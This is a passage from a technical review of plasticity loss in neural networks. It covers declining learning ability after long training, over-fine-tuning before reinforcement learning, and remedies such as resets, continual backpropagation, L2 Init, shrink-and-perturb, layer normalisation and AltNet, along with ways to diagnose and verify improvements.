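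After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was never part of the main training. They measured the area under the validation-loss curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster. They also reset the optimiser before every task, so its old averages could not cause a decline in learning speed.

Every size eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. Larger models first improved, as the other languages helped them learn the new one. The improvement was more than 1.5% in the largest. If $P$ is the number of parameters, the decline begins at about task number

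$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}.$$

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that a model with one billion parameters will begin to decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 9 trillion tokens. Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the sizes tested. Three small models also declined when they trained on a mix of all eight languages, so the decline does not require abrupt changes of task.

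The decline is measured against each model's own performance after the first cycle, not against that of a newly initialised network. A model could get slightly worse at learning Vietnamese and still learn it much better than a network that has never seen text. The results therefore show that further training eventually reduces the benefit of earlier training, but not that a trained language model becomes worse at learning than a newly initialised one.

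Internal measurements did not show why the models lost plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three models examined in detail, and its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Weight size and the behaviour of attention heads were not consistently related to plasticity loss either.

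Reward training does not always reduce plasticity. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game with two answers, A or B, at each of two turns. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, and the other received the first copy's rewards whatever it answered. Schulz then reset the optimiser, standardised the scale of the weights and trained both on a new version of the game. The copies that had controlled their rewards learned faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected net reward. Their partners learned about as fast as copies that had received no reward training. In a second experiment, both copies trained on identical answers, and control still helped. However, the reward training lasted only 64 updates on a very simple task.

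### Too much fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers before reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *When RL Fails after SFT* whether too much fine-tuning makes reinforcement learning less effective. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning.

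After 32 epochs, the model's average entropy per token was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 epochs. The 32-epoch model was slightly better before reinforcement learning but gained less from it. Its weights moved less even though its gradients were larger, which can happen with Adam when the gradients keep changing direction.

The researchers tried two repairs before starting reinforcement learning. The first averages the over-trained weights with those of the base model, the version from before fine-tuning. The second finds the tokens where fine-tuning changed the model's entropy most, identifies the neurons that contribute most to the model's scores for those tokens, and resets those neurons to their base-model weights. The table gives average scores, weighting maths and other subjects equally.

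| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, averaged with the base model | – | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, both repairs | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| 2 epochs, both repairs | – | 17.6 |

The over-trained model still improved by 4.9 points, so over-training reduced the benefit of reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. Averaging produced most of the recovery. The repaired model's gain of 12.1 points is larger than the real benefit because the repairs first cut its score nearly in half, so the final scores are a fairer comparison. The repairs also raised the final average of the model trained for only 2 epochs, but its maths score fell from 20.0 to 18.9 while its score on other subjects rose. Some of the benefit may therefore come from recovering the base model's general knowledge.

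The differences were small for Qwen3-8B, which learned to use tools in simulated customer service. The over-trained model's final average was 52.5, compared with 53.9 after the repairs and 53.8 for the moderately trained model. Both repairs also require the base model, which may not be available.

Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, which they define as a reduced ability to improve through reinforcement learning. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes a model that learns little from rewards because it always gives the same answer, even if its network is healthy.

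### Other reasons for a plateau

When a model's responses lose variety, which researchers call entropy collapse, GRPO loses the comparisons it learns from. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero. This also happens when a model has learned the task. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time will get all 16 responses in a group right about 85% of the time, and those groups provide no reward signal.

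These cases can look alike in a training log, but they need different remedies. *Scaling Up RL* found that a higher sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, only delayed entropy collapse, while a small KL penalty or a higher upper clip limit slowed it. If the model has already learned the task, it needs harder problems. Neither case requires changes to the weights.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of problems a model can solve while raising its average score. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes this loss to interference between problems and to training that mostly reinforces those the model could already solve. This loss is closer to forgetting than to plasticity loss, since the model might quickly relearn the lost solutions if it were shown them.

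Supervised training can tell these causes apart because it supplies the answers, so learning does not depend on the model's exploration. One could fine-tune a stalled model and a copy saved before reinforcement learning on the same new material, with fresh optimisers and no KL penalty. The earlier copy is a better control than a randomly initialised network, which would first have to learn the language. If the stalled model learns as fast as the earlier copy, the plateau probably comes from its responses, its rewards or its reference policy. If it learns more slowly from a similar starting loss, it has probably lost plasticity.

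## Renewing or restraining the weights, and choosing a remedy

If a network learns new targets more slowly than a newly initialised one, even with a restarted optimiser, its weights need to change. Some remedies replace weights with new random values. Others add a penalty that holds the weights near a chosen value, or change the architecture so that units stay responsive. In the broadest comparison for PPO, small corrections at every gradient step worked better than occasional resets of the output layer.

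### Resets

A full reset removes dead units, cloned units and oversized weights, and takes almost no computation, but it also erases the agent's policy. An off-policy agent can relearn from its replay buffer, whereas PPO must start again from data collected by an untrained policy.

A partial reset keeps more of the policy. The simplest version reinitializes only the output layer. At fixed intervals, ReDo reinitializes the units whose dormancy score is below a threshold. Dohare and colleagues tried 15 pairs of threshold and interval for PPO on the simulated ant. The best pair, used with a weak L2 penalty, did much better than plain PPO, but its performance still declined and was worse than that of PPO with L2 alone. They describe this comparison as preliminary.

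Plasticity injection adds new weights without changing the network's behaviour at first. It replaces a layer $h_{\text{old}}$ with

$$h_{\text{old}}(x) + h_a(x) - h_b(x),$$

where $h_a$ and $h_b$ start with the same random weights and only $h_a$ trains. The two new parts cancel at first, so the output stays the same until $h_a$ begins to learn.

This can have little effect in a linear output layer, because the three parts add up to a single linear layer with weights $W_{\text{old}} + W_a - W_b$, and $W_a$ receives the same gradient that $W_{\text{old}}$ would have. Under plain gradient descent, the network would learn exactly as it did before.

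### Continual backpropagation

Continual backpropagation spreads the renewal over the whole of training and chooses the units that matter least. It scores each unit by its utility, a running average of the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|.$$

Each gradient step is followed by four operations in every hidden layer:

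1. Update each unit's utility and add 1 to its age.
2. Multiply the number of mature units, those older than $m$ updates, by the replacement rate $\rho$, and add the result to a running count.
3. When the count exceeds 1, take the mature unit with the lowest utility, draw new incoming weights for it and set its outgoing weights to zero.
4. Set that unit's utility and age to zero and subtract 1 from the count.

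With a replacement rate of 0.0001 and 256 eligible units, the count of units due for replacement grows by 0.0256 per update, so the layer renews about one unit every 39 updates. A PPO agent that takes 320 gradient steps per batch would renew about eight units per layer each batch.

The zero outgoing weights prevent the new unit from disturbing the network's output. They also give it a utility of zero, so without protection it would be the next one replaced. But protection slows renewal. Dohare and colleagues used a threshold of $m = 10{,}000$ for PPO. At a replacement rate of 0.0001, the layer eventually settles with half of its 256 units too young to replace, and one of the other 128 is replaced about every 78 updates.

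The method adds little computation because it needs only sums over weights and outputs that the program already has, but tuning it is difficult. With PPO, the results depended strongly on the replacement rate, and Dohare and colleagues added a weak L2 penalty because performance was very sensitive to the settings without it. Because the utility reflects only current data, the method may also overwrite a unit that was useful for an earlier task.

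In the preprint that preceded their *Nature* article, Dohare and colleagues used a more elaborate utility. It subtracts the unit's average output $\bar h_i$ and divides by the size of the incoming weights $v_{ji}$:

$$\frac{|h_i - \bar h_i|\,\sum_k |w_{ik}|}{\sum_j |v_{ji}|}.$$

The difference matters for units stuck at a high value. A tanh unit that always outputs 1 can have high utility under the simpler formula but has zero utility under this one. Neither formula detects cloned units. In an ablation, Dohare and colleagues found that every part of the longer formula helped. By contrast, *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) compared two versions of the utility and found barely any difference.

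### Pulling the weights back

Four other methods change all the weights slightly, or move them halfway to new values at longer intervals. In the table, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is a new sample from the initialization distribution, $\theta_0$ is the network's starting weights, and $W$ is the weight matrix of one layer.

| Method | Rule | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink-and-perturb | Replace $\theta$ with $(1-\beta)\theta + \beta\theta_{\text{new}}$ | A random draw for every weight |
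| L2 regularisation | Add $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss | Almost none |
| L2 Init | Add $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ to the loss | A stored copy of the initial weights |
| Parseval regularisation | Add $\lambda\lVert WW^\top - sI\rVert_F^2$ for each layer but the last | A matrix product per layer |

Suppose a weight started at 0.1, has since grown to 0.5, and no longer affects the loss. L2 regularisation moves it towards 0, while L2 Init moves it back towards 0.1. Shrink-and-perturb with $\beta = 0.5$ changes it in a single step to 0.25 plus half of a new random value.

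The regularisation target matters most for units that have stopped contributing. L2 regularisation can shrink both their incoming and outgoing weights to nearly zero. The gradient on each set of weights depends on the size of the other, so neither then learns much. L2 Init instead pulls the weights back toward their initial values. Kumar and colleagues describe this as implicitly and smoothly resetting weights with low utility.

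The optimiser determines how quickly this happens. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.001$, halving the gap between a weight and its target takes more than a million steps. With Adam, a weight whose only remaining gradient comes from the penalty moves by about the full learning rate at each step, so it returns from 0.5 to 0.1 in roughly 1,300 steps. Weights that still receive large gradients from the task move back much more slowly.

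Kumar and colleagues tested L2 Init on five sequences of image tasks, with ten seeds each, and it was among the three best methods on all five. Ordinary L2 prevented the loss of plasticity on two but did poorly on the other three. L2 Init performed much worse when the researchers drew a new random target at every step instead of keeping $\theta_0$.

This is probably because random targets drawn at every step mostly cancel, so on average they pull the weights towards zero. Soft shrink-and-perturb, which applies the shrink-and-perturb rule after every gradient step, does the same. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\sigma_0$ and the task gradient is zero, the weights settle at a standard deviation of about $\sigma_0\sqrt{\beta/2}$. With $\beta = 10^{-6}$, that is less than a thousandth of $\sigma_0$. The method is therefore mostly weight decay, although even a little noise can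 separate cloned units.

Parseval regularisation, from *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), controls the angles between the incoming weight vectors of a layer's units as well as their lengths. The diagonal entries of $WW^\top$ are the squared lengths of these vectors, and the off-diagonal entries are the inner products between them. The penalty pushes the lengths towards $\sqrt{s}$ and the inner products towards zero. When both reach these targets, the layer stretches signals equally in all directions, so no signal fades or explodes.

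If a layer has more units than inputs, its weight vectors cannot all be orthogonal, because they outnumber the dimensions. The orthogonality penalty also ignores biases, so a large negative bias can still make a ReLU output zero for every input. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 units, computing $WW^\top$ takes four times as many multiplications as a forward pass on a minibatch of 64. The test framework *Plasticine* defines the penalty without the square, so a coefficient tuned for one version will not suit the other.

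### Layer normalisation and concatenated ReLUs

Layer normalisation and concatenated ReLUs change the architecture, and adding either to a trained network would alter its outputs, so it is best to include them from the start.

For each state, layer normalisation computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a layer's pre-activations and passes on

$$g_i\,\frac{z_i - \mu}{s} + b_i$$

for each unit $i$, where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are trainable. It costs little and can help revive dead ReLUs. A dead unit's pre-activation still affects the mean and standard deviation, so some gradient from the active units reaches its incoming weights.

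Growing weights still reduce the effective learning rate in a normalised network. To counter this, the normalise-and-project method in *Plasticine* periodically rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm.

Normalisation does not always protect plasticity. Dohare and colleagues tested online normalisation, which estimates its statistics over successive examples, on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. It improved accuracy on early tasks, but accuracy later fell below that of ordinary training, and the network ended up with more dead units. This result may not apply to layer normalisation, which computes its statistics across the units of a single layer for one state.

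A concatenated ReLU gives each unit two outputs, $\max(z,0)$ and $\max(-z,0)$, so the next layer receives twice as many inputs and the number of weights roughly doubles. To keep the total constant, Kumar and colleagues removed between 9% and 31% of the units, depending on the network.

### Juliani and Ash's comparison on PPO

Juliani and Ash compared most of these methods on PPO, which matters because researchers had developed them mainly for supervised learning or off-policy agents. They used the jewel-collecting grid, three platform and maze-like games from ProcGen (CoinRun, Jumper and Fruitbot), and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The ProcGen games changed between rounds in the same three ways as the grid. The table summarises the grid results.

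| Method | Shuffled pixels | Replaced layouts | Added layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-layer reset | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Plasticity injection | Worse than no remedy | Worse than no remedy | Worse than no remedy |
| Concatenated ReLU | Failed | Worked | Worked |
| ReDo | Helped | Helped | Worse than no remedy |
| L2, L2 Init and both forms of shrink-and-perturb | Helped | Helped | Helped |
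| Layer normalisation | Worked in training, but worse than no remedy on unseen layouts | Worked in training | Worked in training |

Juliani and Ash call the successful weight methods "regenerative" because they bring the weights back towards their initial distribution. Soft shrink-and-perturb generalised best to unseen layouts. Adding layer normalisation to either soft shrink-and-perturb or L2 Init solved both the training and generalisation problems, and the combination with soft shrink-and-perturb performed best across all the settings.

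The ranking was similar on ProcGen. Layer normalisation, L2 Init and soft shrink-and-perturb were again the most effective on CoinRun, while output-layer resets, plasticity injection and concatenated ReLUs did not fully solve the problem.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must explore many rooms before it earns much reward, so its inputs change as it learns even though the game stays the same. Juliani and Ash trained an agent with an exploration bonus on this game, and both L2 Init and soft shrink-and-perturb raised its reward, averaged over 20 runs. Juliani and Ash did not test the other methods on this game because of the computation required.

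The failures of plasticity injection and concatenated ReLUs are weaker evidence against those methods than they seem. The researchers applied plasticity injection only to the policy and value output layers. If those layers were linear, as is usual in PPO, the injection could hardly have changed how they learned. The networks with concatenated ReLUs had half as many parameters in the affected layers, which may partly explain their poor results.

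The comparison also favours remedies that work well on shuffled pixels, because the researchers tuned every method on that kind of change. They ran five seeds per method on the grid and ProcGen games. They scored each method by how much its performance changed after the end of the first round, so a method that learned slowly at first could show less decline without reaching a higher final reward.

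Larger weights and more dead units were each correlated with a greater decline in reward. When Juliani and Ash analysed five measurements together, weight size still predicted training performance, but the number of dead units no longer did. For performance on unseen layouts, only the number of dead units remained predictive. These are correlations, but they suggest that weight size alone is not enough to predict how well an agent will generalise.

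### Resetting one network while another acts

Performance drops after a full reset, which makes the reset less useful. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) trains two networks to avoid this drop. The active network controls the agent, while the passive one learns from the same experience. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the active network and the two swap roles. A reset network therefore trains for a full interval before it controls the agent.

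In tests with SAC on four simulated bodies, at replay ratios of 1 and 4 with ten seeds each, AltNet had the highest average return over training in seven of the eight settings. On average, it beat plain SAC by about 38%, ordinary full resets by 12% and an ensemble method that resets one network at a time by 6%. Its advantage over the ensemble was often uncertain, because their confidence intervals were clearly separated only on the cheetah.

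The gains did not come from having more parameters, because the results barely changed when the researchers shrank both networks to match the total size of a single SAC network. Using four networks gave no further benefit. Performance fell when the researchers stopped resetting after 400,000 steps. It also fell when they cut the replay buffer from 1 million to 400,000 transitions, so the method depends on a large store of experience when it runs with SAC.

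The PPO version of AltNet has no replay buffer, so the passive network learns from the active network's latest batches. On the simulated ant, AltNet reached nearly twice PPO's return and kept it until the end of the 10 million steps, while PPO with ordinary resets collapsed after each reset. AltNet swapped its networks every 200,000 steps, so each was reset every 400,000 steps. It avoided these collapses because each newly reset network learned from the active network's data before replacing it.

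The AltNet results are good evidence that PPO can survive full resets, but weaker evidence about why resets help. Maheshwari and colleagues used return as a proxy for plasticity. Their PPO agents had no entropy bonus and a trainable exploration noise that started at 1, so a reset that includes this parameter restores exploration as well as reinitialising the weights. They did not compare AltNet for PPO with L2 regularisation or continual backpropagation, which need only one network. AltNet trains two, which roughly doubles the computation for gradient steps.

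### When two remedies are worse than one

Layer normalisation and resets address different problems and can be combined, but Bordne and Biedenkapp found that the benefit depends on the type of noise. Across the three control tasks in their SAC experiments, with five seeds per setting, resets alone outperformed the combination at every level of observation noise tested. The combination did better when noise was added to the actions.

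Direct plasticity measurements offer a partial explanation. With resets alone, the loss of plasticity after each reset became smaller until it was negligible. With layer normalisation added, plasticity kept falling after every reset. Layer normalisation mainly prevented the value estimates from diverging but still allowed some plasticity loss. It is unclear why layer normalisation interfered with the resets.

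This is consistent with Juliani and Ash, whose successful combinations used PPO and changed the weights gradually, whereas the noise results concern full resets in SAC, whose critic learns from its own estimates. The noise results also show that a remedy can be unnecessary, since neither resets nor layer normalisation improved the final return on the easiest task, which was to make a simulated walker run.

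Bordne and Biedenkapp found that plasticity fell fastest early in training. They suggest resetting often at first and less often later, which would interrupt a trained policy less, but they did not test this schedule.

### Keeping a collection of policies

All the methods so far try to keep one network trainable. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, keep many policies and choose a new starting point for each task. Their method, TeLAPA, first trains a policy with PPO. It then randomly changes the policy's weights and saves the variants that perform well but behave differently, aiming for about 256 per task. For each new task, it briefly trains a varied selection of saved policies and continues with one that seems to adapt well.

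The TeLAPA experiments used a sequence of small grid worlds in which earlier tasks returned. The table gives averages over 20 runs. For each task, the threshold is 90% of the best success rate reached by agents trained from scratch.

| Method | Success rate | Steps to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New agent for each task | 0.37 | 7.75 million |
| One saved policy per task | 0.53 | 5.49 million |
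| Continued training of one agent | 0.59 | 6.55 million |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 0.59 | 6.30 million |
| L2 Init | 0.18 | 9.54 million |
| TeLAPA | 0.71 | 3.35 million |

TeLAPA had the best averages, although the uncertainty in the number of steps was large. It took 1.3 times as long as continued training, and its memory use peaked at about 53 gigabytes. It also forgot more than the agent that saved one policy per task, so its main advantage was in learning and relearning.

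In 35.5% of the pairs of tasks, some saved policy adapted better to the new task than the old task's best policy did. This supports keeping several policies, though choosing the best of many short, noisy trials exaggerates their advantage. Saving several gives the agent more chances to start from a network that is still useful, but it does not restore plasticity to any one network.

L2 Init's poor result contrasts with its success in Juliani and Ash's tests, and the strength of the penalty could explain the difference. In their experiments, the best coefficient was 0.01 on CoinRun, a hundred times larger than the best coefficient on the grid, 0.0001. A penalty strong enough to preserve plasticity in one environment may prevent the agent from learning at all in another.

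### Choosing a remedy

Choosing a remedy starts with three tests, each on a separate saved copy of the agent. The first restores the exploration noise, the second restarts the optimiser, and the third trains the copy on fixed new targets and compares it with a freshly initialised network trained on the same targets. The following table lists a first remedy to try for each result. The remedies are not ranked, because the evidence for them comes from different algorithms and tasks.

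| Diagnosis | First remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring exploration noise restores learning | Keep the noise higher | Noisier behaviour |
| Restarting Adam restores learning | Set its two decay rates equal | May not be enough over long training |
| Many dead units | Continual backpropagation with weak L2 | Sensitive to the replacement rate |
| Large weights without normalisation | Soft shrink-and-perturb or L2 Init | Too strong a pull stops learning |
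| Large weights before layer normalisation | Rescale each layer to its initial norm | Sudden rise in the effective learning rate |
| Diverging values in an off-policy agent | Layer normalisation, or full resets with the buffer kept | Return drops after each reset |
| Probability ratios far out of range, but healthy features | A stricter trust region | Slower adaptation |

The type of algorithm then rules out some options. For an off-policy agent with a large buffer, full resets are simple and well tested. For PPO, continuous methods are safer because they preserve the policy and can be used without knowing when the task changes. Soft shrink-and-perturb with layer normalisation is a reasonable default for a new PPO agent, because the combination did best in the broadest comparison. For an existing agent without layer normalisation, soft shrink-and-perturb alone can be a first step.

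A temporary drop in return matters most on real equipment. A simulated robot can fall for 20,000 steps after a reset with little harm, but the same behaviour could damage a real one. AltNet avoids most of that drop but requires a second network. If computation is limited, L2 Init and continual backpropagation need much less of it. A collection of policies makes sense mainly when tasks recur and there is enough memory and time to test several starting points.

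Remedies are best added one at a time, beginning with a weak setting. Dohare and colleagues found that both L2 regularisation and shrink-and-perturb could make plasticity loss worse outside a small range of settings. Experience with resets and layer normalisation also shows that a second remedy can undo part of the first one's benefit.

### Combining weight renewal with a trust region

A trust region can reduce damage from the next update, but it does not revive units that are already dead. Renewing the weights can restore those units, though a later update can still push a probability ratio far out of range. Combining the two methods is therefore most promising when an agent has both damaged features and excessive policy changes.

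There is good evidence for combining PPO's ordinary clipping with weight renewal, since Juliani and Ash, Dohare and colleagues, and Maheshwari and colleagues all did so in their experiments. There is much less evidence for adding renewal to a stricter or different trust region. Neither Tang and colleagues' tests of C-CHAIN nor Moalla and colleagues' tests of PFO included such a combination, and the tests of PFO and GTR in networks with layer normalisation did not isolate the effect of the normalisation.

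A program that combines PFO with continual backpropagation should replace dead units between batches, before PFO stores every unit's pre-activations as the reference for the next batch. If it replaces a unit partway through a batch, PFO will pull the new unit back towards the dead unit's stored values. A full reset should also happen between batches, because the new policy would otherwise have extreme probability ratios on data that the old one collected.

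The program should also clear Adam's averages for the renewed weights and the step count Adam uses to correct those averages while they have little history. If it clears the averages but keeps a large step count, the first step will be too large at the usual decay rates, as it is when the task suddenly changes.

A small experiment can test whether the stricter trust region and weight renewal are both necessary. It trains four agents from the same saved checkpoint: one unchanged, one with the stricter trust region, one with weight renewal, and one with both. If the agent with both does no better than the one with renewal alone, the stricter trust region is restricting updates without any benefit.

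### Checking that plasticity has improved

A higher return is not enough to show that a remedy reduced plasticity loss, because the remedy can also raise return by improving exploration, steadying the updates or making PPO better at a fixed task. The most direct check is to train copies of the treated agent, the untreated agent and a fresh network on the same new targets. All three should use the same saved states, the same number of steps and the same optimiser, started afresh, with any penalties switched off.

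Bordne and Biedenkapp's probe is convenient for this, because every network starts with about the same error. If $P$ is the fraction of that error a network removes, the share of the lost plasticity that the remedy has recovered is

$$\frac{P_{\text{treated}} - P_{\text{untreated}}}{P_{\text{fresh}} - P_{\text{untreated}}}.$$

For example, if the fresh network removes 80% of the error, the untreated one 35% and the treated one 65%, the remedy has restored two thirds of the lost plasticity.

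Any network will pass this test just after a full reset because it is new. Methods that use resets should therefore be tested just before the next reset, when the network has had the most time to lose plasticity. For AltNet, that is immediately before the active network swaps roles.

Random targets may not resemble the next real task, so the second check is to train the same three agents on a task that none of them has seen. All three should start with the same exploration noise and run without it in the final evaluation. If the treated agent improves on the real task but not on the probe, the remedy probably helped through transfer, exploration or more stable training. If it improves on the probe but not on the real task, lost plasticity was probably not limiting its performance.
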